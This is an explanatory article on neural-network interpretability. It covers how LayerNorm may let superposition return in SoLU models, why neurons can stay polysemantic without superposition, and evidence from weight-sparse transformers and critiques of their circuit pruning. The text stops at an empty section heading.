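The first two rows contain a feature on one neuron and a feature spread over four. SoLU makes the spread feature nearly ten times shorter than the single-neuron feature. But LayerNorm then divides each list of eight numbers by its standard deviation, which always leaves a vector of length √8, or about 2.83, so the two features end up equally long. Later layers therefore receive the spread feature at full strength. Elhage and colleagues did not see this in the neurons because they examined the activations before the extra LayerNorm. There, the spread feature appears as four values of 0.18, which would hardly ever be among a neuron's strongest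 examples.

In the third row, a spread feature, this time on neurons 5 to 8, occurs together with a strong single-neuron feature. After LayerNorm, the neurons carrying the spread feature differ from the silent ones by only 0.04, compared with 2 when the spread feature occurs alone. This agrees with the authors' hypothesis that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Under this hypothesis, features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the rest have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is active.

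The algebra makes the same point more generally. Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same sum, and LayerNorm gives the same result whether or not its input has been divided by a constant. So

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x · exp(x))

and the sum has no effect on the model's output. A model trained with x · exp(x) in place of SoLU would behave identically. The sum only changes the numbers that researchers see before the normalization. The exponential still favors strong inputs over weak ones on the same token, which may be why SoLU neurons remain cleaner than ordinary ones even with LayerNorm.

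*Softmax Linear Units* explains that LayerNorm was added in the hope of fixing the scale of the activations and making training easier. The paper suggests that LayerNorm also let superposition through in small activations, which it calls "smuggling". It describes the recovery of performance once the model could use superposition again as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for the superposition hypothesis.

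The recovery in performance has another possible explanation. Suppose that every feature has its own neuron and that k of them are active with equal strength. Softmax gives each one a share of at most 1/k, so without LayerNorm a feature becomes ten times weaker when nine others occur with it. With LayerNorm, it weakens only by a factor of about the square root of k, or roughly three here. LayerNorm would therefore help a SoLU model even if it had no superposition. This might also be why SoLU alone hurt the performance of larger models more, if they have more features active at once. The recovery is consistent with both explanations.

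### Looking for the hidden features

Elhage and colleagues looked for more direct signs of smuggling by collecting examples at many activation levels, before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, the examples after the LayerNorm included many more that didn't fit the neuron's apparent meaning, mainly where the activation was weak. One author studied a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, by sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fit that meaning. Unrelated examples were much more common among the weak activations after the LayerNorm than before it.

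This check was informal and covered a single neuron. The author who sorted the examples knew which side of the LayerNorm each came from, so his expectations could have influenced the sorting. "Softmax Linear Units" acknowledges this but considers the effect too striking to be an artifact. LayerNorm also magnifies activations on every token where the whole layer is quiet, so unrelated tokens will rise in the ranking whether or not later layers use them. The check shows that LayerNorm amplifies weak, unrelated activations, but it doesn't show that the model relies on them.

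In *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of concrete open problems, Neel Nanda (2023) proposed three ways to look for smuggling in a small SoLU model he had trained. The first was to measure how much the LayerNorm's scaling varies between tokens, since a constant factor could not amplify some features more than others. The second was to look for neurons that are weak before the LayerNorm but have a large direct effect on the model's output. The third was to look for tokens where the whole MLP layer has a large effect but no single neuron does. These tests are simplest in a one-layer model, where the MLP layer affects the output only directly.

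Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, tried all three on Nanda's one-layer model during a hackathon. The scaling varied with the input. It grew with the length of ordinary sentences and of a repeated word, but for strings of random words it peaked at about 15 tokens and declined steadily after 25. They then removed activations among the weakest 10% before the LayerNorm and found no distinct group whose removal did unusual damage. They also picked out positions where the MLP layer mattered but no neuron stood out. If smuggling were common, LayerNorm should have magnified those positions more than others, but they found no difference.

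They reported finding no compelling evidence for the hypothesis and left the question open. They warn that they wrote the report quickly and that nobody had checked the results carefully. If they removed the weak activations one at a time, as their plots suggest, the second test was also likely to miss the effect, because a feature spread over a hundred neurons loses only about 1% of its strength when one of them goes to zero. Removing all the weak activations together would be a better test.

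Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) offer less direct evidence on whether LayerNorm restores the superposition that SoLU removes. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, they used a trained linear map to join the early layers of one small model to the late layers of another. The models used either SoLU or GeLU and had three or four layers and about 10 million parameters. At every layer they tried, feeding SoLU activations into a GeLU model raised the loss more than the reverse. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, so that GeLU models carry useful information that SoLU models lack, although ordinary performance tests hardly show the difference. If so, LayerNorm didn't restore all the superposition. But the experiment measures only how usable the information is to another model, and doesn't show which features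 are missing or where the others went.

The informal post *Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition* comes closer to measuring superposition directly, testing a range of activation functions in the 2022 toy model. When features were very sparse, SoLU produced less superposition than ReLU but "a lot more low-level superposition". At least in the toy model, some of the overlap seems to have moved to smaller values instead of disappearing.

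### Testing other constraints for displaced features

The same problem can arise with any constraint that covers only part of a network. If the constraint prevents one efficient way of representing extra features but leaves another available, weights that use the other will perform better, and training will tend to produce them. In SoLU models, the network can still represent extra features with small activations that a later step rescales.

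A penalty on the size of activations has a similar loophole. For ReLU neurons, halving a neuron's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights halves its activations, and so the penalty on them, without changing what the network computes. This wasn't possible in the toy models because they used the same weight matrix in both directions, but an ordinary layer has separate incoming and outgoing weights. Weight decay limits this rescaling by penalizing large outgoing weights, but doesn't rule it out.

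A stricter constraint can stop a model from hiding features in small activations. Some models keep only the K strongest neurons in a layer and set the others to exactly zero, so LayerNorm has no weak values to magnify. But features could still be stored as combinations of the K active neurons, and a limit on MLP neurons alone doesn't restrict the residual stream or the attention layers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take SoLU as a sign that local constraints may not remove a network's incentive to compress information through superposition. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by setting most of its weights to zero, although some polysemantic nodes remain in those models too. Their account of the smuggling relies on the 2022 paper and is more confident than the later checks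 justify.

A test for displaced features should examine neurons over their full range of activation, which automated scoring makes practical. A language model writes an explanation of a neuron from examples, and the score measures how well the explanation predicts the neuron's activations on other text. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) explains that the choice of test text matters a great deal. A small random sample may contain no instances of a rare feature. Adding the examples with the strongest activations fixes this but tends to favor explanations that are too broad. Sampling across the range of activations better tests whether an explanation can distinguish strong activations from inactivity.

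*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a sampling scheme of this kind on a model that keeps only the strongest neurons. For each of 100 random neurons, a language model wrote a description from the strongest examples and then used it to classify 20 new ones. The neuron was inactive on ten of these, and the other ten were sampled in proportion to how strongly they activated it. The average accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model and 0.667 for a dense model of the same width, where guessing would score 0.5. Including inactive examples corrects one fault of the SoLU study, but the scheme still favors strong activations. An activation of 3.5 is 19 times as likely to be chosen as one of 0.18, which is typical of the spread feature in the table.

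Even a perfect score of this kind would reveal little about smuggling if researchers scored the neurons only before the normalization. They would also need to score the same neurons after it, then remove all the weak activations at once and measure how much the loss rises. Comparison with a control model that has the extra LayerNorm but an ordinary activation function, like the 16-layer one that Elhage and colleagues trained, would show how much of any difference comes from the normalization.

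Researchers could also remove the LayerNorm from a trained SoLU model. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that further training can remove every LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model with only a small rise in loss, such as 0.03 for GPT-2 XL, the largest. If this also worked on a SoLU model, it would suggest that the extra LayerNorm had mainly made training easier. A rise in loss close to the original 30–50% penalty would show that the trained model depends on the rescaling, although not necessarily for superposition. The further training would also change the other weights, so even if the rise were small, researchers would have to score the neurons again to check whether the features had stayed on them.

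## Why neurons can keep several meanings without superposition

The SoLU models could still store features in superposition using small activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts at Anthropic to rule out superposition entirely by training models with sparse activations, in the extreme case one-hot activations, where only one neuron in the layer is active at a time. With one active neuron, the layer cannot store extra features in combinations of neurons, so superposition is impossible. Individual neurons still responded to several features. The passage on these runs gives no model sizes or scores, so the case rests mainly on the accompanying argument, which led the researchers to call training without superposition "more fundamentally non-viable."

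### One neuron and four features

Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A to D, and a different token follows each. Language models learn by minimizing cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. If a model spreads its prediction evenly over g tokens, including the correct one, its loss is ln g.

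If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always chooses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, so training favors it.

This happens because an on/off neuron conveys the most information when it fires half the time. A neuron dedicated to a feature present on 1% of inputs is nearly always off and can lower the loss by at most 0.056, about a twelfth of the maximum for a neuron that fires half the time. Most features in language are rare, so dedicating each of a layer's few neurons to a single feature lowers the loss only a little.

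Whether this counts as superposition depends on the definition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, require that feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover each feature. No decoder could do that here, because the neuron's output is the same for A and B. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a milder case, which it counts as a form of superposition. In it, 100 neurons each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, while the residual stream separately records which kind of text it is. A post-hoc decomposition method with access to the residual stream could separate the Python features from the romance ones, but no method can recover a distinction that the activations don't contain.

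### When the pressure to share disappears

A layer of n on/off neurons, at most one of them on, has n + 1 possible states, including the state where all are off, so the model can sort its inputs into at most n + 1 groups. With three neurons, each of the four features gets its own state, the loss is zero, and every neuron has one meaning. With eight features and two neurons, splitting the features into groups of three, three and two gives a loss of 1.00. Giving each neuron a single feature leaves the other six features in one group and gives a higher loss of 1.34.

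The same arithmetic for 1,000 equally likely features shows how the advantage of sharing depends on the layer's width. A model with no information has a loss of 6.91.

| Neurons | Loss with one feature per neuron | Loss with the best grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.83 | 4.51 |
| 100 | 6.12 | 2.29 |
| 500 | 3.11 | 0.69 |
| 900 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 999 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 neurons, sharing makes a very large difference. With 900, the best grouping pairs up 198 features and gives each of the other 802 its own state, so nearly nine in ten neurons are monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues conclude that architectural changes can't produce *fully* monosemantic language models. The argument supports this for layers with fewer neurons than features. It is much weaker evidence against using a wide enough sparse layer to make a model mostly monosemantic, which other researchers later tried in language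 models.

The result in the first example also depends on the four features being equally common. If A makes up more than 40% of inputs, a neuron that fires on A alone gives the lower loss.

The on/off assumption, on the other hand, understates the incentive for features to share a neuron. Suppose the neuron fires at strength i for feature i, where i runs from 0 to 3, and the model gives token i a score of 10(ih − i²/2) when the neuron fires at strength h. The correct token then scores at least 5 more than any other, and the average loss is about 0.01. One neuron distinguishes all four features, but its meaning depends on how strongly it fires. Something like this may happen in practice. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Anthropic reported in January 2024 that forcing the activations of a one-layer transformer to be sparse can lead it to represent features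 nonlinearly.

Letting more neurons fire at once doesn't remove the problem either. A layer of 1,000 on/off neurons has 1,001 states if at most one can be on, and 500,501 if at most two can. The extra states reduce ambiguity, but the model can use pairs of neurons to represent features, which makes superposition possible again.

### Why squared error behaves differently

The argument depends on the loss function. Suppose that the same neuron must help rebuild a list of four numbers, 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the others, and that training minimizes the squared error. If the neuron fires only on A, the best output for the other inputs is ⅓ for each of B, C and D. The error is then ⅔ on three quarters of inputs, or ½ on average. If the neuron fires on A and B, the best output is ½ for each of A and B when it fires and ½ for each of C and D when it doesn't. The average error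 is again ½.

In general, the error is the number of features minus the number of groups, divided by the number of features, whatever the sizes of the groups. With eight features and two neurons, the error is ⅝ whether the three groups have sizes 3, 3 and 2 or 1, 1 and 6. Squared error can't rise above 1 here, so confusing six features gives only slightly more error than confusing three, whereas cross-entropy keeps growing with the number of features confused.

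A small change can break this tie in favor of the monosemantic neuron. If errors on A count double, firing on A alone gives a loss of 0.5, compared with 0.625 for firing on A and B. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar pattern, in which many features get either a full dimension or none, depending on their importance.

This is why Bricken and colleagues could reject sparse activations for building language models and still use them in sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, so its loss is squared error. It can also have many more units than the layer it is trained on, up to 256 times as many in their experiments.

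But the tie assumes that features never occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that when features often occur together, the joint need for accuracy and sparsity also makes autoencoder units polysemantic. Squared error therefore removes one reason for features to share units but leaves others.

### Sharing by accident

A layer can also have polysemantic neurons when it has enough neurons for every feature and no benefit from sharing them. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte et al., 2023) traces this to the random initial weights. Its toy model is a variant of the one from 2022, with n features, m ≥ n hidden neurons and no biases. Each training input contains exactly one feature, and the loss includes a penalty on the size of the hidden activations.

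At the start, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron. The training signal strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them by the same amount. Weights above a threshold therefore grow and the rest shrink. The threshold rises during training until each feature is left with a single neuron, usually the one with the largest weight at the start.

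Two features have their largest weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and one or both move off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the features form an opposite pair like those in the 2022 models, and the ReLU on the output removes the error. Both features then stay on the neuron, even though giving each its own neuron would achieve the same loss. Since there are about n²/2 pairs of features, roughly n²/(4m) neurons should be polysemantic.

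Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed with this formula fairly well. It gives 64 shared neurons when there is one neuron per feature, and about four when there are 16 times as many neurons as features. Reducing the number to one would take about 16,000 neurons. Widening the layer is therefore an inefficient way to reduce this kind of polysemanticity, even though it would give every feature room for its own neuron.

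Changing the training process might take less compute. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature. They present this as an untested idea.

A commenter on the post objected that the result probably depends on the features never appearing together. Opposite pairs fail when both features are present, so training would have a reason to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. If two independent features each appear on 1% of inputs, only one input in 10,000 contains both and gives training a reason to separate them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* adds that noise in training could outweigh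 an incentive this weak. The result also depends on the penalty on activations, which developers seldom use in ordinary models. Without it, individual hidden neurons would have no special meaning, just as individual dimensions of the residual stream have none.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) gives a different reason to expect features to share neurons in a layer with neurons to spare. In the networks it studies, a group of neurons represents each feature, and the groups overlapped after training even when there were fewer features than neurons. The paper suggests that training is more likely to end in an overlapping arrangement because many more arrangements overlap than don't. For example, there are 1,728,000 ways to assign three out of ten neurons to each of three features, and only 16,800 of these, about 1%, have no overlap.

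Some neurons may also seem polysemantic because researchers have looked for the wrong features. A network can multiply two numbers with the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, using neurons that respond to the sum and the difference. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find neurons that respond to both, though the network has only two quantities to represent. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives this example but does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model. Its author thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

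### Training toward monosemantic solutions

If several solutions have the same loss, researchers may be able to choose which one training reaches. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* with 512 features, about eight of which were present in each input. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 feature values into 64 numbers, and a network had to recover the original values using a layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024 of them, with squared error as the loss. They then presented the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

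Networks trained at different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and five more had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to most features, and the researchers could not work out what these networks were doing.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out interference as they do in the pentagon. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every neuron with a bias of about −1. At first no neuron fired and the network couldn't learn. They let weight decay slowly shrink the biases until neurons began to fire, then turned the decay off for the second half of training. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a similar or slightly lower loss. The best network trained with an activation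 penalty was about as monosemantic but had a higher loss.

About 65 neurons remained polysemantic, one more than the number of inputs to the layer. Together they added a small linear correction to the output, which raised each feature's reading slightly in proportion to its strength. In this case, the researchers could explain even the polysemantic neurons.

The result has limits. When the layer had between 256 and 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and they did better only when there were more neurons than features. Monosemantic neurons almost disappeared when about 128 features were present at once, twice the number of inputs to the layer. In a harder task, computing absolute values, a negative starting bias also needed a high learning rate or slower weight decay, so Jermyn and colleagues call the method somewhat fragile. They also used squared error throughout,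 so their success doesn't refute the cross-entropy argument, which Jermyn helped write a year later.

Extra neurons also require more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by removing many of the connections in the wider layers, but even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that ordinary dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. They chose the missing connections at random before training, so training could not influence which ones to keep.

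## Training transformers with few nonzero weights

Jermyn and colleagues removed connections at random, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, let training determine which ones to remove. The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then looked for the circuits behind simple behaviors. According to the post announcing the paper, their central bet was that a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, would be easier to understand.

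### Keeping only the largest weights

The architecture is close to that of GPT-2, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, which Gao and colleagues call channels. In each training step, the optimizer first adjusts every weight to lower the prediction error, as usual. The procedure then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero, so that every matrix has the same fraction of nonzero entries. The limit also applies to biases and to the matrices that carry tokens into and out of the residual stream.

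A connection removed at one step can return later, because the optimizer computes an update for every weight, including those at zero. A zeroed weight becomes nonzero again if its next update is larger than the smallest weight the matrix would otherwise keep. Training can therefore search for useful connections, although Gao and colleagues think this search is inefficient.

Training starts with a dense model. The number of nonzero weights allowed falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The learning rate rises in proportion to one over the square root of that number, so it is ten times as large when a hundredth of the weights remain. Without this adjustment, gradually reducing the number of nonzero weights brought no benefit. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights so that fewer neurons stop firing altogether.

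Two other changes make the models easier to interpret. In most places inside each layer, the model keeps only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. It also uses a normalization that divides by the typical size of the activations without subtracting their mean. Zeros therefore stay zero, unlike with the LayerNorm in the SoLU models.

The model also has one dense part, a table that records which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

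### Why few connections discourage smeared concepts

Suppose the outputs of ten neurons depend on whether the current token is inside a string. If a single residual stream channel carries this information, the neurons need ten weights to read it. If it is spread over eight channels, they need 80. A dense model has those 80 weights anyway, but a sparse model has a fixed number of nonzero weights, and the extra 70 could have reduced the error elsewhere. Training therefore favors putting a concept on one channel and using no more neurons for it than necessary.

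The limit on nonzero weights also gives individual channels a meaning they lack in ordinary transformers. In a dense model, rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change the output. Doing the same in a sparse model would fill its matrices with nonzero entries, exceeding the limit.

Gao and colleagues could widen their models without adding nonzero weights, so neurons were less scarce than in an ordinary layer. This weakens the pressure for rare features to share a neuron under cross-entropy loss but doesn't remove it, because the models still have only thousands of channels. They found that sparse weights let them keep more activations at once without the features becoming polysemantic, but that making the activations too sparse worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability.

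SoLU and sparse autoencoders encourage each feature to be active only occasionally, but these features may still all be connected to one another. The team's post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* treats sparse connections between features as a separate property.

### Measuring the size of a circuit

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between `.add` and `+=` after the variable's name.

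The model is divided into nodes. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual stream channel and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of nodes that still performs it. Each node has an adjustable number that determines whether it stays in the circuit, and they trained these numbers to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes kept. They froze each deleted node at its average activation over the training data, which is called mean ablation. The same nodes are kept for every prompt and token. The final circuit is the smallest one found that reaches a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability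 of about 86%. Guessing between the two answers would give a loss of 0.69.

Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with the same prediction error on ordinary code. This held at every level of task accuracy the researchers tried, and they could make the circuits as accurate as they liked by allowing more edges.

Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, which shows that the circuit is sufficient. Freezing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, which shows that the model depends on them. The second test matters because a search over thousands of nodes could find a set that can do the task but that the model doesn't normally use.

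Among models of the same total size, those with sparser weights had smaller circuits but higher prediction error. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both. One reason is that the position of a nonzero weight also carries information. Choosing one position among a million takes about 20 bits, and choosing one among a billion takes about 30, so the same number of nonzero weights can specify more functions in a larger model.

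Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. Training on more data lowered the prediction error but didn't help interpretability, since it generally made the circuits larger.

### How one model closes a string

Gao and colleagues also studied circuits for three tasks by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, so these examples show the method at its best.

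The simplest circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which gives each token a query, a key and a value, each a single number in this circuit. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. It then writes an average of the values, weighted by these shares, into the current token's vector.

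Two neurons in the first MLP layer process the token that opens the string. One fires for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query at the end of the string is always the same positive number, so the head attends most to the earlier token with the strongest key. If the opening mark scored 8 and 99 other tokens scored 0, the mark would get about 97% of the attention. The head copies the mark's value to the end of the string, where a positive number favors a double closing mark and a negative number a single one.

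The researchers checked that the query is constant by fixing it at one value on all their training data. This raised the prediction error by 0.000026 nats, while removing the query raised it by 0.000147. The four central components (two neurons, the key-query channel and the value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few edges, the researchers thought that someone might find this circuit without knowing in advance which task to study. On the full range of training text, some of the circuit's nodes keep exactly the same meaning and others do not.

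### Counting brackets and predicting a failure

In the second task, the model must decide whether to close a list with one square bracket or, for a nested list, two. It first detects opening brackets from their token embeddings. An attention head in the third layer then attends about equally to every token, so it averages this signal over the whole context and writes the result to one channel of the residual stream. The model uses this average as its estimate of nesting depth.

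A head in a later layer uses the depth estimate as its query. Its attention sink, an extra term, absorbs attention unless another token scores highly enough, so the head responds only when the depth is above a threshold. The head's output makes the model produce two closing brackets.

Averaging is a poor way to count brackets, because the average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens average 0.10, and one averages 0.05. Two among 60 tokens average only 0.03, so by this measure a long nested list is shallower than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket, and it did, even with no nodes removed. They also correctly predicted that an extra opening bracket in an earlier code comment would make it close a flat list with two.

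Dense models of similar ability also failed on longer lists, which suggests that the weakness is not limited to sparse models. The dense models may also average over the context, but their behavior alone cannot show that they do, since long lists could cause errors for other reasons.

The core of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges after some simplification by hand. The researchers removed an attention layer that wrote nearly the same signal to the same channel as an earlier layer, and enlarged the earlier layer's signal to compensate. To check that the removed layer was redundant, they replaced its output with a linear function of the earlier signal. This raised the error on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 when they set the output to zero. The full explanation also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 further edges. Someone who didn't already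 know the task would probably struggle to trace this circuit.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token that gives it a value. When the name appears again, a second head finds the earlier token carrying the same name and copies the type from there. The researchers only partly explained this circuit.

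### What stays hard to read

Many nodes in the sparse models still serve more than one function, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues report that concepts are often spread across several of these nodes, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition across small groups of nodes may always be useful, or that their models are too narrow. Their models have thousands of channels, while sparse autoencoders often have millions of units.

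The strength of an activation can also carry information. In the bracket counter, the same channel takes different values outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested one. Some attention keys also grow steadily through the text, which makes the model attend more to recent tokens. To see how common this is, the researchers replaced each node's activation with one of two values. Circuits for many tasks still worked, and the replacement tended to work better in larger models. It also worked better in models with more nonzero weights, but those models have larger circuits. A model with the smallest circuits may therefore have activations that are harder to describe as on or off.

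The residual stream is not sparse. Training enforces sparsity on the weights and on what each layer reads from the stream and writes to it, but many small writes can add up to a vector with few zeros. Activations in the stream still became more concentrated as the weights became sparser, even though training did not constrain them directly.

### An independent test of the pruning

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one for choosing a pronoun that matches a name, and for a version of this task with two people in the sentence. For telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models did better than the dense one, and by a smaller margin. Many of the circuits looked interpretable, but Drori found several cases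 where they didn't describe what the original models were doing.

In the first task, the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a pattern a model would not learn from normal stories. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that answered correctly more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. Pruning can therefore assemble a small circuit for a behavior the model never had.

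A pruned circuit can also misrepresent how the full model produces a real behavior. In the full model, an attention head for the pronoun task attended strongly to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token and worked only because the remaining value nodes were nearly inactive except on names. Pruning also changed what other nodes represented. One activated positively on male names in the full model but negatively on female names in the circuit.

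The clearest test used sentences in which one person does something and another responds to them, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The correct rule is to match the pronoun to the first person's gender. Because the pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it cannot have been relying on the opposite-gender rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences because they had learned the opposite-gender rule.

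Normalization probably explains part of this. Deleting nodes makes the residual stream smaller, and the final normalization then magnifies what is left, much as LayerNorm magnified weak activations in the SoLU models. A few nodes that each push weakly toward the right answer can therefore look sufficient. When Drori kept the normalization at its original scale, circuits of the same accuracy became much larger. They handled same-gender sentences better in a model with 3,072 channels but worse in one with 1,024, so fixing the scale doesn't fully solve the problem.

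Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and takes no position on whether weight-sparse training is promising. Drori's experiment also differs from the original in an important way, because it set deleted nodes to zero instead of freezing them at their average. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that freezing might have been more faithful and might have given about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on the post, who appears to have worked on the original paper, was surprised that zeroing gave smaller circuits and said that the team had generally found the opposite. The commenter also called the examples of nodes with changed behavior very clear.

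Gao and colleagues had already written that their circuits would not pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. In that test, a circuit must still work when any supposedly irrelevant node is given its activation from other text, and when nodes exchange activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. They argued that freezing nodes at their average activation should not make circuits look much better than they are, because unusual activations should usually harm a model. That is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but pruning searches for the rare choices that help. The nonsense circuit would fail their necessity test, since removing it cannot damage an ability the full model lacks, but the circuit with uniform attention would pass because the full model also needs its value nodes.

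A second commenter, who works on breaking networks' weights into simpler components, offered an explanation and a remedy. In the commenter's example, nodes A, B and C add +1, +3 and −3 to the score for the right answer, for a total of +1. Keeping B alone gives a score of +3 and looks like a good explanation, but in the full model B and C cancel. The commenter proposed letting an opponent choose which nodes outside the circuit to delete, to try to make the circuit fail. The opponent would delete A and keep C, the score would fall to zero, and pruning would have to include A in the circuit as well.

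### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single weight to zero in the unpruned model and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules, written as short Python functions, for when the weight matters. One rule picks out the words `import` and `from`.

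To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back. They then restored it only where the rule did not apply, which should recover very little. This second step penalizes overly broad rules, and they also rejected any rule that applied to more than half of the text. A weight passed if both parts of the score averaged at least 0.75 out of 1 over ten samples of new text, with a margin large enough to rule out chance.

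| Model | Weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights in the MLP layers. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter passed. One neuron that responds to numbers had nine nonzero input weights, each with its own rule, including separate rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

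This is better evidence than circuit size that sparse training changes the model itself, because it doesn't involve a search over subsets of nodes. But most nonzero weights still failed. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that tracks something more abstract would count as uninterpretable. The rules also identify only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The proportion that passed varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although it was always higher for the sparse models.

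A larger replication gave mixed results. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a weight-sparse version of GPT-2 Small with 26.77 million nonzero weights and tested it on four standard language tasks. On two of them, freezing the supposed circuit barely reduced performance or even improved it. But only about 68% of the weights were zero, the model had no limit on activations, and the researchers ranked nodes by an estimate of their effect instead of training a selection. Gao and colleagues had found that such rankings give much larger circuits than learned pruning. The result suggests that mild sparsity is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about models with 99% or more zeros.

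Yan and colleagues also tried starting from the ordinary GPT-2 Small. They approximated each of its weight matrices as the product of two sparse ones, then adjusted the nonzero entries with some further training. With the same number of nonzero weights, the resulting model had a slightly lower loss than the sparse model (3.44 compared with 3.45), and its circuits worked on all four tasks. The further training used 20.6 million tokens instead of 2.9 billion, not counting the text on which GPT-2 had already been trained.

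### Why sparse models cost so much

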